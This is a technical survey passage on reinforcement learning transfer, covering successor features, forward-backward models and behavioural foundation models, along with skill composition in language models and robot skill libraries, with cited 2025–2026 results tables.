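To set a new goal, someone labels a sample of recorded states, typically up to 10,000, with rewards, and the program averages *B*(*s*)*r*(*s*) over the sample to get a code for the task. If only one state in the sample earns a reward, the code is that state's *B* vector times a constant, and the agent heads for that state. A goal-conditioned policy could do this too, but the code can also represent a reward for running fast or staying upright, which no single goal state captures. The agent doesn't practise the new task, but whoever sets the goal needs a way to score thousands of states.

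Other methods feed a description of the reward directly to a policy. In Functional Reward Encoding, a network compresses a sample of states and their rewards into a code, and the policy trains on many artificial rewards encoded this way. HILP places states in an abstract space where the distance between two states matches the travel time between them, and trains a policy to move in any direction through that space.

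Di Ventura and colleagues compared the errors of three methods in a grid world of four rooms, small enough for them to calculate every error exactly. GPI had larger errors when its library had no policy suited to the new reward. Universal successor features avoided this problem but were less accurate because one model had to cover all tasks. The forward-backward method had no error from approximating the reward. Most of its error came from the imperfect factorisation, which improved as the vectors got longer. The total errors were of similar size, so none of the methods was clearly best.

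### Behavioural foundation models

A behavioural foundation model is an agent that trains in one environment without task rewards and then returns a policy for any reward someone specifies, though that policy may be poor. Most of these models use successor features or forward-backward representations, and they differ mainly in how they learn to describe states.

Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, asked whether a simple way of learning that description would be enough. Their method, RLDP, trains an encoder that turns each state into a vector, together with a second network that predicts the vectors of the next five states from the current vector and the actions taken. Alone, this objective makes the vectors of different states increasingly similar, because similar vectors are easy to predict.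 Vectors that are too similar can't express many different rewards, so RLDP adds a penalty that keeps their entries varied and uncorrelated. It then freezes the encoder and trains successor features and policies on top of it.

Jajoo and colleagues compared RLDP with the forward-backward method (FB), with proto successor measures (PSM), which build every policy's successor measure from shared components, and with a random, untrained encoder. All four learned from the same exploratory recordings of simulated bodies, then received 16 rewards for tasks such as standing, running and reaching a corner. These are average scores, out of a possible 1,000:

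| Body (four tasks each) | Random encoder | FB | PSM | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 198 | 764 | 712 | 624 |
| Cheetah | 128 | 377 | 434 | 436 |
| Quadruped | 171 | 554 | 546 | 613 |
| Point mass | 183 | 610 | 629 | 671 |
| All 16 tasks | 170 | 576 | 580 | 586 |

Learning a description of states clearly matters, but the three learned versions have similar average scores. The table does not support ranking them, because it covers only four seeds and scores on some tasks varied by more than 100 points between seeds. Despite the similar averages, scores differed widely on some individual tasks. On the walker flip task, FB scored 977 and RLDP scored 493. All three did badly when the point mass had to reach the bottom right corner, with scores between 123 and 273.

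RLDP also worked with a simulated humanoid that has 69 action dimensions. The encoder learned from 5 million recorded steps, and the policies then trained for 20 million more, with an added objective that kept their movements close to recordings of real people. On 45 requested behaviours, RLDP was competitive with the other ways of learning the encoder. On some, such as raising the arms, it beat a reference model that learned both its encoder and its policies while acting. Every method fell short of that reference on crawling and rotating.

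TD-JEPA, another 2026 model, trains its encoder and its successor features together. One network predicts the discounted sum of future state vectors, and the encoder that produces those vectors learns from the same prediction error. This is meant to solve a problem with two-stage training, where features learned in the first stage may not suit the second.

*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested TD-JEPA, FB and three other models on nine tasks that gave rewards only for success. In five tasks a four-legged robot navigated a maze, and in four a robot arm handled objects. With the usual way of calculating the task code, FB succeeded in 41 per cent of attempts on average and TD-JEPA in 33 per cent. On a task with two cubes, both succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time, so a model can accept any reward and still rarely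 succeed at the task.

### Rewards that don't fit the features

The original guarantee for successor features requires the new reward to be an exact weighted sum of the features. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extend it to any reward in the same environment:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (‖*r* − *r*′‖ + distance from *r*′ to the nearest source reward + ε)

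Here *r* is the true reward, *r*′ is a reward that the features can express, and each distance is the largest difference over all states and actions. The first term accounts for the error caused by the difference between *r* and *r*′.

Suppose the features are "cup on the table" and "plate on the table", and the reward is 1 per step while both are there and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of the features can express this, because each object alone must earn 0, which would make both weights 0. The closest approximation gives each feature a weight of 1/3. It predicts a reward of 1/3 for either object alone, where the true reward is 0, and 2/3 for both, where the true reward is 1. The largest error is 1/3, so with γ = 0.9 the guarantee's first term alone allows a loss of 6.7, in a task where no return can exceed 10. The guarantee is useful only if the error is much smaller.

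As a remedy, the 2018 paper also proposes using the rewards of earlier tasks as the features. Each successor feature is then an ordinary *Q* value, the value of the policy on one of those tasks. Designers don't have to invent abstract features and only need to check whether the new reward is roughly a weighted sum of the old ones. Adding one training task that gives a reward for a cup and a plate together would solve the problem above. Barreto and colleagues used this method in a three-dimensional environment with only first-person images as input, and report that it produced very good policies on unseen tasks almost instantly.

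Forward-backward representations also represent some rewards badly in practice because their vectors have a limited length, even though they don't assume that rewards are a weighted sum of chosen features. Bagatella and colleagues point out that, in addition, some goals can't be written as a reward for each step. In their simplest example, one state has two actions, and the goal is to use both equally often. If one action has a higher reward, always taking it is optimal. If the rewards are equal, always taking the first action is as good as choosing between them at random. A model that returns the best policy for each reward may therefore never return one that uses both actions equally often.

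Soft FB, the version by Bagatella and colleagues, adds a bonus for randomness during training. Policies are almost random for codes near zero and become more predictable as the codes move away from zero. Bagatella and colleagues prove that, with exact training, the resulting set of policies contains a nearly optimal one for any goal that is a smooth function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. The theorem doesn't specify which code to use, so the program has to search for it. The search requires no new training, but it makes the method less clearly what Di Ventura and colleagues would call zero-shot.

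### Gaps in the training data

In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) examined the successor measures that an FB model had learned for a simulated walker. A successor measure counts visits, so it can't be negative, but many of the model's values were negative and others were enormous.

Part of the trouble comes from the second training step, in which the policy chooses an action in the next state. If the recordings don't contain that action, the network has to estimate its consequences without data. Since the policy favours actions with high estimates, it tends to select those that the network has overestimated, and the error spreads to earlier states. An earlier remedy, which lowers the estimates for actions missing from the recordings, corrected only some of these errors.

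Zheng and colleagues' model, BREEZE, estimates the next state's value using only recorded actions. It then trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high value for the current code. It also uses more expressive networks, including a diffusion model, which can represent several different good actions in the same state. Enlarging the original networks had not helped. BREEZE achieved the best or nearly the best results on two sets of benchmark tasks, with both full and reduced datasets.

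RLDP avoids part of the problem because its encoder learns to predict what followed the recorded actions and never evaluates actions generated by a policy. Jajoo and colleagues tested it on six datasets covering a narrow range of behaviour, with ten seeds each, and it beat the other methods on five. In this test, they also kept every method's policy close to the recorded actions. But each dataset came from agents trained on the same reward used in the test, so the results show more about learning from narrow data than about pursuing an unfamiliar goal.

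Staying close to the data makes a policy safer but limits what it can do. If the recordings never show the robot opening the cupboard, none of these methods can be expected to produce a policy that fetches a plate from inside it.

### Changed dynamics

Successor features and successor measures predict what a policy leads to in one environment. If the floor becomes slippery, those predictions are wrong for every reward, including the old ones.

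Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, treat the dynamics in the same way as the reward. They assume that the probability of each next state is also a weighted sum of known features, with weights *p*, and they learn a matrix τ such that

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *p* · τ(*s*, *a*) · *w*

An agent can then insert new reward weights *w* and new dynamics weights *p* at once, and apply GPI as before.

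The prediction is exact if the new dynamics match those the stored policy learned under. Otherwise, the formula uses the new dynamics only for the first step and the old ones for everything after it. Nikulski and colleagues extend the GPI bound to include this error, which depends on κ, a limit on the total difference between the old and new probabilities of the next state. Even a small change in dynamics can make this bound useless. Suppose the reward stays the same, the weights and features have length at most 1, γ is 0.9, and κ is 0.01 for every stored task, which means that up to half a percentage point of probability moves from some outcomes to others. The bound then allows a loss of 20, but returns can only lie between −10 and 10, so it guarantees nothing. Every stored task must have dynamics close to the new ones, because GPI may take its action from any stored policy.

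The method did better in an experiment than the bound would suggest. The environment was a three-by-four grid with one good exit, one bad exit, a penalty for each step and a chance of slipping sideways. The researchers trained the agent on four combinations of step penalty and slipperiness, then tested it on 620. It chose the optimal action in 93.6 per cent of states, compared with 86.7 per cent for universal successor features trained on the same four environments. A version trained with varied slipperiness but a fixed step penalty reached 91.3 per cent, so most of the improvement came from handling the dynamics.

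The test was small, and the researchers gave the agent the true weights for both reward and dynamics. Almost all the test values also lay between the training values. The share of correct actions is not the same as the return, because a wrong move beside the bad exit lowers the return far more than one in a distant corner.

### Incomplete observations

A robot often can't detect that the floor has changed, or can't observe everything that matters. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) describes two ways that incomplete observations can cause errors in a forward-backward model. If *F* receives them, the model misidentifies the agent's situation and so predicts the wrong future. If *B* receives them, the model misidentifies which states earned the reward and so calculates the wrong code. A robot whose camera can't distinguish a full cupboard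 from an empty one might make both errors.

One study added noise to the observations of three simulated bodies, or blanked out observations at random 20 per cent of the time. In five of the six settings, FB scored less than half as much as a version given the full state. The study then gave *F*, *B* and the policy each a memory network that summarises the last 32 observations and actions. This model did far better, and with the quadruped it came close to the version given the full state. Feeding in the four latest observations instead worked less reliably, and gave worse results for the cheetah than using no history.

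The type of memory also mattered. Jeen and colleagues got their best results from a gated recurrent unit, an older design that updates a running summary at each step. When both *F* and *B* used transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, training collapsed, and the researchers don't know why.

Another experiment changed the bodies' mass and damping without telling the agent. After training at 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal values, FB without memory did fairly well at the normal values, matching an FB agent trained on the test dynamics for two of the three bodies. At twice the normal values, outside the training range, it did worse than an agent trained on those dynamics for all three. FB with memory matched or outperformed the other methods in every case. A history of actions and their results gives clues about a body's mass that a single observation lacks.

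### Calculating the wrong code

Even if a model has learned a good policy for the new goal, it has to use thousands of labelled states to identify that policy. The usual method is least squares, which chooses the policy code whose predicted rewards have the smallest total squared error. Tu and colleagues argue that this can select the wrong behaviour because ordinary states far outnumber the few that matter most.

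In a simplified example, the encoder describes each state by a single number. In 90 ordinary states, the number is 1 and the reward is 0.1 for staying upright. In the goal state, where the cup is on the table, the number is −1 and the reward is 1. The least-squares code is (90 × 0.1 − 1)/91, or about 0.09. It predicts a reward of 0.09 for the ordinary states and −0.09 for the goal, so the selected policy avoids putting the cup on the table. A code of −1 would fit the 90 ordinary states much worse but would rank the goal first.

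Tu and colleagues prove that the loss from using predicted rewards is at most the largest error in those rewards multiplied by the difference between the selected policy's state visits and the best policy's. Wrong predictions therefore do no harm if they lead to the right behaviour. Nobody knows the best policy's visits in advance, so their method, BLS, relies on a rule of thumb that good policies spend more time in high-reward states. It starts from the least-squares code and adjusts it to widen the gap between the predicted rewards of high-reward and low-reward states, with a penalty for moving too far from the original predictions. The adjustment takes about a second and leaves the model unchanged.

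On the nine maze and object-handling tasks, these were the average success rates in per cent:

| Model | Least squares | BLS |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 31.1 | 39.1 |
| FB | 40.8 | 44.8 |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6 | 45.3 |

FB appears clearly better than TD-JEPA when both use least squares, but the two perform about equally well with BLS. A comparison between models can thus depend on a calculation done after training. BLS also made HILP perform as well as a goal-conditioned version of the same model, which received the goal directly and succeeded in 37.7 per cent of attempts.

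Describing states in more detail can make the problem worse. In one maze, with the same number of labelled states, HILP with least squares succeeded 74 per cent of the time when its state vectors had 50 entries, but only 9 per cent when they had 500. BLS succeeded 88 per cent of the time with 50 entries and 80 per cent with 500. The agent with the longer vectors still had the skill, since a different code could retrieve it.

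BLS doesn't always help. In one of the large mazes, it lowered FB's success rate from 51.5 to 45.7 per cent, and the right strength for the penalty depends on whether rewards are frequent or rare. A better code also can't supply a skill that the model lacks. On the two-cube task, BLS raised HILP's success rate from 3 to 26 per cent, but FB and TD-JEPA stayed below 4 per cent. Practising on the new task doesn't always improve a model's behaviour either. Averaged over five models, two methods that use practice succeeded in 21 and 28 per cent of attempts after 20 practice episodes per task. Without practice, least squares succeeded in 29 per cent and BLS in 35 per cent.

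## Can skills learned separately be combined?

A robot that can open a cupboard, grasp a plate and set it on a table may still fail to fetch a plate from the cupboard, because it also has to combine those skills. Researchers use "combine" for at least three things. An agent can run skills in sequence, starting each where the last stopped. It can join parts of different past experiences to reach a goal that no single experience reached, which researchers call stitching. Or it can nest one operation inside another, as in *f*(*g*(*x*)), where it has to work out from the expression which operation uses which result.

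### Skills in sequence

If five skills each succeed 90 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all five succeed 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). For the whole sequence to succeed 90 per cent of the time, each skill has to succeed about 98 per cent of the time. Retrying helps a lot when a failure can be undone, though some failures, such as breaking a plate, can't be. If a robot notices every failure and can try once more, each skill's success rate rises to 99 per cent and the sequence's rises to 95 per cent.

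Failures are often not independent. If they all come from one cause, such as bad lighting that lasts the whole run, the five skills succeed or fail together and the sequence still works 90 per cent of the time. The result can also be much worse than 59 per cent, because one skill may leave the robot in a position that makes the next skill likely to fail. The general formula is

P(sequence succeeds) = P(skill 1 succeeds) × P(skill 2 succeeds, given where skill 1 stopped) × …

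Testing each skill separately doesn't show whether one skill can start where another stops. Suppose an engineer trained a robot's carrying skill with the arm tucked in, but its grasping skill stops with the arm stretched into the cupboard. Both skills could score 95 per cent in their own tests and still never work together. To avoid this handover problem, each option must stop in a state that belongs to the next option's starting set *I*. The engineer could train the carrying skill from the positions where grasping ends, or add a short skill that tucks the arm in. Either repair fixes only one pair of skills, though, and ten skills form 90 ordered pairs.

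Some tasks require an agent to use several skills at once rather than in sequence. In Pac-Man, the player has to collect food while avoiding ghosts, but an agent that alternates between a skill for each ignores the ghosts while it collects food. *Learning to Compose Skills* (2017) proposes learning a function that merges such skills into one policy, and found this more efficient than learning to run them in order. Generalised policy improvement also draws on several policies at every step, but it only picks actions that at least one of them rates highly.

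### Stitching

Suppose a robot has many recordings of trips from its dock to the table, and many of trips from the table to the cupboard, but none from the dock to the cupboard. To make that last trip, it has to stitch the other two kinds together.

A common way to train a goal-conditioned policy is to take a state from a recording, treat a later state in the same recording as the goal, and teach the policy to repeat the action the robot took. If some recordings show the robot going from a dock to a table and others from the table to a cupboard, this produces good examples of each trip, but none with the dock as the start and the cupboard as the goal. Both inputs appear in training, but never together, so nothing in training determines what the policy does when given that pair, and more recordings of the same two trips wouldn't help.

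Methods that learn values from complete recordings have the same gap. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 1, that each step of distance multiplies this value by 0.9, and that each trip takes ten steps. No recording that includes the dock goes on to reach the cupboard, so these methods estimate the dock's value as zero. A method based on the recursive equation for *Q* can first learn that the table is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, when the cupboard is the goal. It can then use the dock-to-table recordings to calculate a value of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, for the dock. This works only if the training program uses the cupboard as a goal while it processes recordings that never go there. The forward-backward method does this when it pairs a recorded transition with an unrelated state.

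Even then, the two sets of recordings need a state in common, or the network has to fill the gap. If the robot always arrives at the table facing the wall and always leaves it facing the room, no recorded state belongs to both trips, and the network has to infer that the robot could turn round. Estimation errors can also build up as a value is passed back through many steps. One remedy is a higher-level policy that chooses an intermediate goal, such as the table, so that the lower-level policy only has to handle pairs of states and goals that appeared in its training. OGBench, a 2024 benchmark for goal-conditioned agents, includes mazes in which the recordings cover only short trips and the test goals are farther away.

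### Nesting operations

It is hard to tell whether a language model has learned to combine two operations or whether the combination was already in its pretraining data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing 25 functions that change a string of letters and giving them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught the functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights. The model was given each function's definition and wrote worked solutions. The researchers then trained it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to learn what each name meant. In a second stage, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final string. The test combined functions that the second stage had left out.

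| Second-stage training | Two nested functions, % correct | Three nested functions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 |
| Supervised training on the model's own correct answers to pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |

After practice on single functions, the model got about 90 per cent of them right. If its errors were independent, it should have solved 0.9², or 81 per cent, of the pairs. It solved fewer than a quarter, which compounding errors can't explain. The model that practised pairs also improved on four nested functions, from 1 per cent to about 15 per cent.

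*OMEGA* (2025) found a similar failure in mathematics. Its models practised two skills separately and often scored above 69 per cent on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, tried the reverse. They used 24 of the same string functions and added ten rules about which earlier results feed a later step. For example, the third function might receive only the first function's output, or the outputs of the first two joined together. In their main experiment, they trained the model only on three-step compositions, first by imitating correct solutions and then by reinforcement learning. They tested it on single functions and on unseen compositions up to eight steps deep. The imitation-only model's accuracy fell quickly with depth. Adding reinforcement learning raised accuracy by an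 average of 40 points across depths on unseen compositions, and by 44 points on single functions, which the model had never practised alone.

In another experiment, Kong and colleagues gave an imitation-trained model 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single operations or three-step compositions. They then tested each version on unseen four-step compositions. The starting model solved 4.8 per cent of them. Training on single operations raised this to 14.8 per cent, and training on three-step compositions raised it to 42.6 per cent.

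The same asymmetry appears in more ordinary programming problems. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to update data structures, which are ways of organising information in a computer. A single-operation task might be to insert the number 4 at position 2 in a list. A composed task gives several insertions and deletions and asks for the final list. The models practised on problems of size 5 to 10, and the test went up to size 30. How much single-operation practice helped depended on the kind of composition:

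- When the task repeated one operation, such as insertion, it helped slightly.
- When insertions and deletions alternated, it helped little or not at all, and the trained model stayed close to the base model as the number of switches grew.
- When the task split into branches whose results had to be merged, accuracy soon fell to nearly zero, although the model made almost no mistakes on the single operations.

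Practice on composed tasks worked much better in all three cases and generally preserved or improved performance on single operations. But accuracy on the branching tasks still dropped sharply as the problems got larger.

To explain the asymmetry, He and colleagues prove that

P(composed task fails) ≤ *C* × ε

where ε is the error rate on single-operation practice problems. *C* measures how much more often a situation comes up in a composed task than in practice, for the situation where this is most extreme. Suppose one awkward situation makes up 1 per cent of the practice problems but occurs once in every ten-step task. A model could get it wrong every time, score 99 per cent in practice and fail every composed task. The formula allows for this, because *C* is 1/0.01 = 100 and 100 × 0.01 = 1. Even if practice matches the composed tasks perfectly, *C* is 10, and a 1 per cent error rate permits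 a 10 per cent failure rate. In the other direction, a wrong first step normally ruins the final answer, so a model that rarely fails composed tasks can't often get first steps wrong.

### Which combinations are hardest?

Depth is only one source of difficulty. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree, so solutions with the same tree have the same structure, whatever numbers they use. Ordinary puzzle generators produce far too many simple sums, so the researchers chose the structure first and then found numbers to fit it.

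Their models trained on puzzles with three and four numbers and also improved on larger ones. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, found at least one correct answer to 68 per cent of the five-number puzzles and 41 per cent of the six-number ones. In another test, the researchers removed the structure *A* ÷ *B* + *C* and all its four-number extensions from training. The model still learned to use them, first the three-number form and then the longer ones. The base model could already write such expressions but very rarely used them on puzzles that needed them, so training seems to have taught it when to use them.

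With four numbers, the model did best when both halves of the solution were equally complex. When it divided one pair of numbers by another, as in (*A* + *B*) ÷ (*C* − *D*), 88 per cent of its answers were correct. This fell to 77 per cent when a three-number expression came before the division sign, and to 61 per cent when it came after, as in *A* ÷ (*B* − *C* ÷ *D*). Park and colleagues suggest that the last form is hard because the model has to commit to "*A* ÷" before writing the complicated part. In a model with 7 billion weights, the gap between the two uneven forms shrank to 3 percentage points for division and slightly reversed for subtraction. A large enough model may therefore largely overcome this difficulty, at least in small puzzles.

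Every puzzle in this study required at least two operations, so no model practised an operation by itself. Practice with some combinations helped with others, but the results can't show whether such practice is necessary.

### Is practice on composed tasks necessary?

In both the string and data-structure experiments, models learned to combine operations far better by practising combinations than by practising the operations alone. These results don't rule out some ability to combine operations without such practice. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one became a quantity in the next. Models that had practised only the original problems already solved 40 to 70 per cent of three-problem chains, depending on model size. Practice on two-problem chains raised this from 40 to 69 per cent for the smallest model and from 70 to 80 per cent for the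 one that had started highest. These models probably started so much higher than the ones in the string experiments because pretraining text contains a lot of multi-step mathematics but not the string experiments' functions, such as func_16.

It is less clear how much of the ability comes from reinforcement learning and how much the model already had. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) tested a small model on arithmetic problems with disguised numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of steps, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers taught some models to work only forwards, some only backwards, and some to do either at random. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forwards-only models levelled off at about 60 per cent and the backwards-only models at about 50. Models that knew both methods reached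 at least 95 per cent by learning which to use for each kind of problem. No model invented a method it hadn't already learned, and the researchers conclude that reinforcement learning refines existing patterns of reasoning and doesn't create new ones.

Yuan and colleagues disagree. They point out that if a model can already solve a problem in some of its attempts, reinforcement learning gives it little incentive to learn anything new, and a test on such problems will show only that it became more consistent. On deeper compositions, which the base model almost never solved however many attempts it had, their trained model kept a large lead. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports their view with a model whose pretraining data the researchers knew completely. The model had learned only chains of simple symbol replacements, and after reinforcement learning it solved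 new problems that it had previously rarely solved even with many more attempts.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a new ability. A model that learns to apply *f* to the output of *g* has gained an ability, but it still uses only operations it already knew. All of these results fit the view that earlier training has to supply the individual operations. In one of Kong and colleagues' experiments, a model whose imitation stage covered every function solved 55 per cent of unseen three-step compositions after reinforcement learning. When the imitation stage left out four functions, the figure fell to 36 per cent, even though the reinforcement-learning stage included them. Reinforcement learning also worked best when its compositions didn't overlap with those in the imitation stage.

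### Does the ability to combine carry over to another task?

Collecting problems that combine skills would be expensive to do for every subject. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this may be unnecessary, because a model that has learned to combine operations in one task can do so in another if it knows the second task's basic operations. They tested this by teaching a model the basic skills for both the string task and Countdown, then training it with reinforcement learning only on nested string functions. It solved 35 per cent of three-number Countdown puzzles, far more than a model that had the same basic skills but no practice in combining them.

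This result is good evidence that something carried over from the string task to arithmetic, but it comes from only one pair of tasks. Llama had also certainly seen arithmetic in pretraining, so the string training might have taught it a general habit, such as finishing one step before starting the next, that made its existing arithmetic more reliable. A second invented task, with operations as unfamiliar as func_16, would be a stricter test.

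Kong and colleagues' results suggest that the ability is less general than this. They trained a model on all 24 functions during imitation, then left eight of them out of reinforcement learning. If the model had learned to combine functions in general, it should have handled those eight as well as the others, but it did consistently worse on compositions that included them. Training on the eight functions alone didn't help much with deeper compositions, while training on compositions that contained them restored much of the lost accuracy. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the model reached 64 per cent on pairs of functions that it had never combined during reinforcement learning. Most likely, the ability to combine functions carries over in part, and practice with the particular functions still improves it.

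The condition about basic skills seems to hold. In further tests by He and colleagues, practice on composed tasks gave their models only modest gains on tasks that required something new, such as organising points in several dimensions or extracting a data-structure problem from a story about clinic appointments.

### Libraries of robot skills

Two robot systems from 2026 build libraries of skills on short tasks and reuse them on longer ones. The skills are written advice and pieces of program code, rather than policies trained by reward. A language model refines them by running a program, finding out why it failed and correcting it, without any change to the model's weights.

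In a typical case from *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot could see a radio on a table but failed to reach it, because its program kept choosing a spot too close to the table's edge, which the route planner rejected. The language model rewrote the program to try other directions of approach, then saved the fix as a skill, with a description of the failure, the conditions for using the fix and a sketch of the code. A skill enters the library only after a second agent reproduces its success.

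To test transfer, the researchers built libraries from up to 90 short tasks in a simulated kitchen and living space. For each of ten unseen longer tasks, such as putting two objects in a basket, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 read the library and wrote one program, with no chance to correct it. The tasks came in two versions, one with objects in new positions and one with changed instructions. These are the average success rates in per cent:

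| Tasks used to build the library | 0 | 25 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New positions | 0.0 | 5.6 | 13.8 | 22.6 |
| Changed instructions | 9.4 | 21.8 | 29.2 | 38.3 |
| Both | 4.7 | 13.7 | 21.5 | 30.5 |

The average success rate rose each time the library grew, but the gain per added task fell from 0.36 points over the first 25 tasks to about 0.23 over the last 40. Results on individual tasks were much less regular. With changed instructions, success at putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket went from 78 per cent with an empty library to 68, then 2, then 70 as the library grew. A task with mugs and plates fell from 16 per cent to zero. Two tasks, which involved a drawer and a microwave, stayed at zero. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some skills may be misleading for a new task. Chance probably also plays a part, because each figure for a single task depends on one program. ASPIRE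 later reached 97.9 per cent on this set of tasks with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, but in that experiment it could practise on the tasks themselves.

*Skill2Real* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates skills from the knowledge of how to combine them. Its system first learns local skills, such as grasping an object, then freezes them and learns task-level programs that put them in order and recover from mistakes. On the same kind of unseen long tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time without a library, 35.3 per cent with the local skills and 56.3 per cent with the task-level programs as well. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.5, 29.3 and 49.0 per cent. These figures compare stages of training, so they don't measure the effect of the number of skills in the library. Success also depends on the model that reads the library. With a slightly earlier version of the two-level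 library, Astra reached 55.3 per cent and Opus 4.6 only 35.3 per cent, which is not far above the 30.5 per cent that ASPIRE achieved with Opus 4.6.

The researchers then gave the frozen library to a real robot arm and ran 20 trials of each task with each version. These are the completion rates in per cent:

| Task | No skills | Task-level programs only | Local skills only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
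| Put an object in a container | 40 | 50 | 80 | 95 |
| Sort objects | 35 | 60 | 80 | 85 |
| Arrange number cubes into an equation | 35 | 40 | 65 | 85 |
| Open a drawer, put an object in, close it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Average | 27.5 | 37.5 | 56.25 | 78.75 |

Averaged over the first three tasks, the gain from having both levels equaled the sum of the gains from each level alone. On the drawer task, however, neither level helped without the other. The robot had to open the drawer far enough for the object to fit, then leave its arm clear so the drawer could close. It completed the task only when it had both reliable movements and a plan for joining them.

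## How quickly can an agent adapt its skills to a new task?

Stored skills often bring an agent close to what a new task needs without getting it all the way there. Practice on the task can close the gap. How much practice that takes depends largely on which part of the agent is free to change, and researchers use four main approaches:

| Approach | Frozen | Learned on the new task | Experience in one example |
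|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Nothing | All the policy's weights | Up to 16 million steps of simulated assembly |
| Controller over skills | The skills | A policy that chooses among them | About 2 million steps in a grid world |
| Code search | The policy network | A code of perhaps a few hundred numbers | 5,000 steps with a simulated body |
| Meta-learning | All the weights | The contents of the agent's memory | A few trials of 10 to 40 seconds |

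The last column can't be used to rank the approaches, because the tasks were so different. It also leaves out earlier training, which took 100 billion steps for the agent that adapted within a few trials.

### Fine-tuning all the weights

The simplest approach is to copy a stored policy and keep training it on the new task. Since none of its parameters are frozen, the policy can in principle learn movements that no stored skill contains. But someone has to choose which policy to copy, and a poor choice wastes training time.

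Guo, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SRSA*, automate this choice for a robot arm that inserts plugs into matching sockets. They took 100 such tasks from a benchmark called AutoMate, kept policies for 90 of them as a library, and treated the other ten as new. Their method has five steps:

1. Run every policy in the library on every library task and record how often it succeeds. With 90 tasks, this gives 8,100 pairs.
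2. Describe each task by the shape of its parts, its dynamics and the actions an expert would take. Nobody has expert recordings of a new assembly task, so the last two come from taking the parts apart, which is easy to simulate because the robot only has to lift the plug out.
3. Train a network to predict a policy's success rate on a task from the descriptions of that task and the policy's original one.
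4. For a new task, try the five policies with the highest predictions and keep the best.
5. Fine-tune that policy with PPO, while also training it to imitate its own most successful actions so far.

The method assumes that the policy with the most success on the new task before practice will also learn it fastest, since its success suggests that the old and new tasks have similar dynamics. High initial success doesn't guarantee good performance after practice, but the rule worked well here. Policies chosen only by the shape of the parts started with lower success rates and took longer to improve.

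After fine-tuning, SRSA succeeded in 82.6 per cent of attempts, averaged over the ten new tasks and five seeds. AutoMate's method, which trains a separate policy from scratch for each task, reached 69.4 per cent. It also needed at least 2.4 times as many samples as SRSA to reach any given success rate. When the only reward was for success, SRSA's average success rate was more than double that of AutoMate's method, probably because an untrained policy seldom inserts a plug by chance.

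These figures don't isolate the effect of transfer, because SRSA's policies also imitated their own successes and the from-scratch policies didn't. Guo and colleagues tested SRSA without self-imitation and found that it learned less steadily. The saving in samples also doesn't count the training of the 90 library policies. Another of their experiments partly addresses this. They started with a library of only ten skills and added ten more at a time, fine-tuning each new policy from one already in the library. By the end, the best policies for the 100 tasks had an average success rate of 79 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for policies trained from scratch, and had needed far less training.

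Guo and colleagues compared two policies as starting points for a new task, one trained on 20 assembly tasks and the other a specialist chosen by their method. The multi-task policy started with lower performance, learned more slowly and finished lower than the specialist. However, it was a larger network and had trained on far fewer tasks than the library covered, so the result doesn't settle which kind of policy is better to start from.

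Fine-tuning can also damage a skill before improving it. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a policy that controlled a simulated humanoid. Every method that updated the whole policy destroyed its skills within a few steps and failed to recover them quickly. The likely cause is that the network that estimates action values trains on little new data, so its early mistakes push the policy in the wrong direction.

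### Training a controller over frozen skills

An engineer can protect the skills by freezing them and training only a controller, a new policy that chooses which skill to run. Each chosen skill runs until it stops or a set time passes, and the controller learns from the reward collected during that run.

Xie and colleagues describe reusable skills as a better action space. An agent with three basic actions can produce 3¹², or about 530,000, different sequences in 12 steps. If it instead picks one of eight skills every four steps, it has only 8³, or 512, sequences to search. The smaller search helps only if one of those 512 sequences solves the task.

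In *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Manenti and Iannelli (2025) tested a small system of this kind, called feudal Q-learning, in a grid world with several rooms. At regular intervals, a high-level policy picks a tile as the next goal. A low-level policy, which earns a reward for reaching that tile, turns the agent or moves it forward. The researchers trained both policies for 5,000 episodes to reach a green tile, then moved the tile to a different room and trained them again. This time only the high-level policy explored, while the low-level one always took the action it rated best. This is close to freezing the low-level skills, although a policy can keep learning after it stops exploring.

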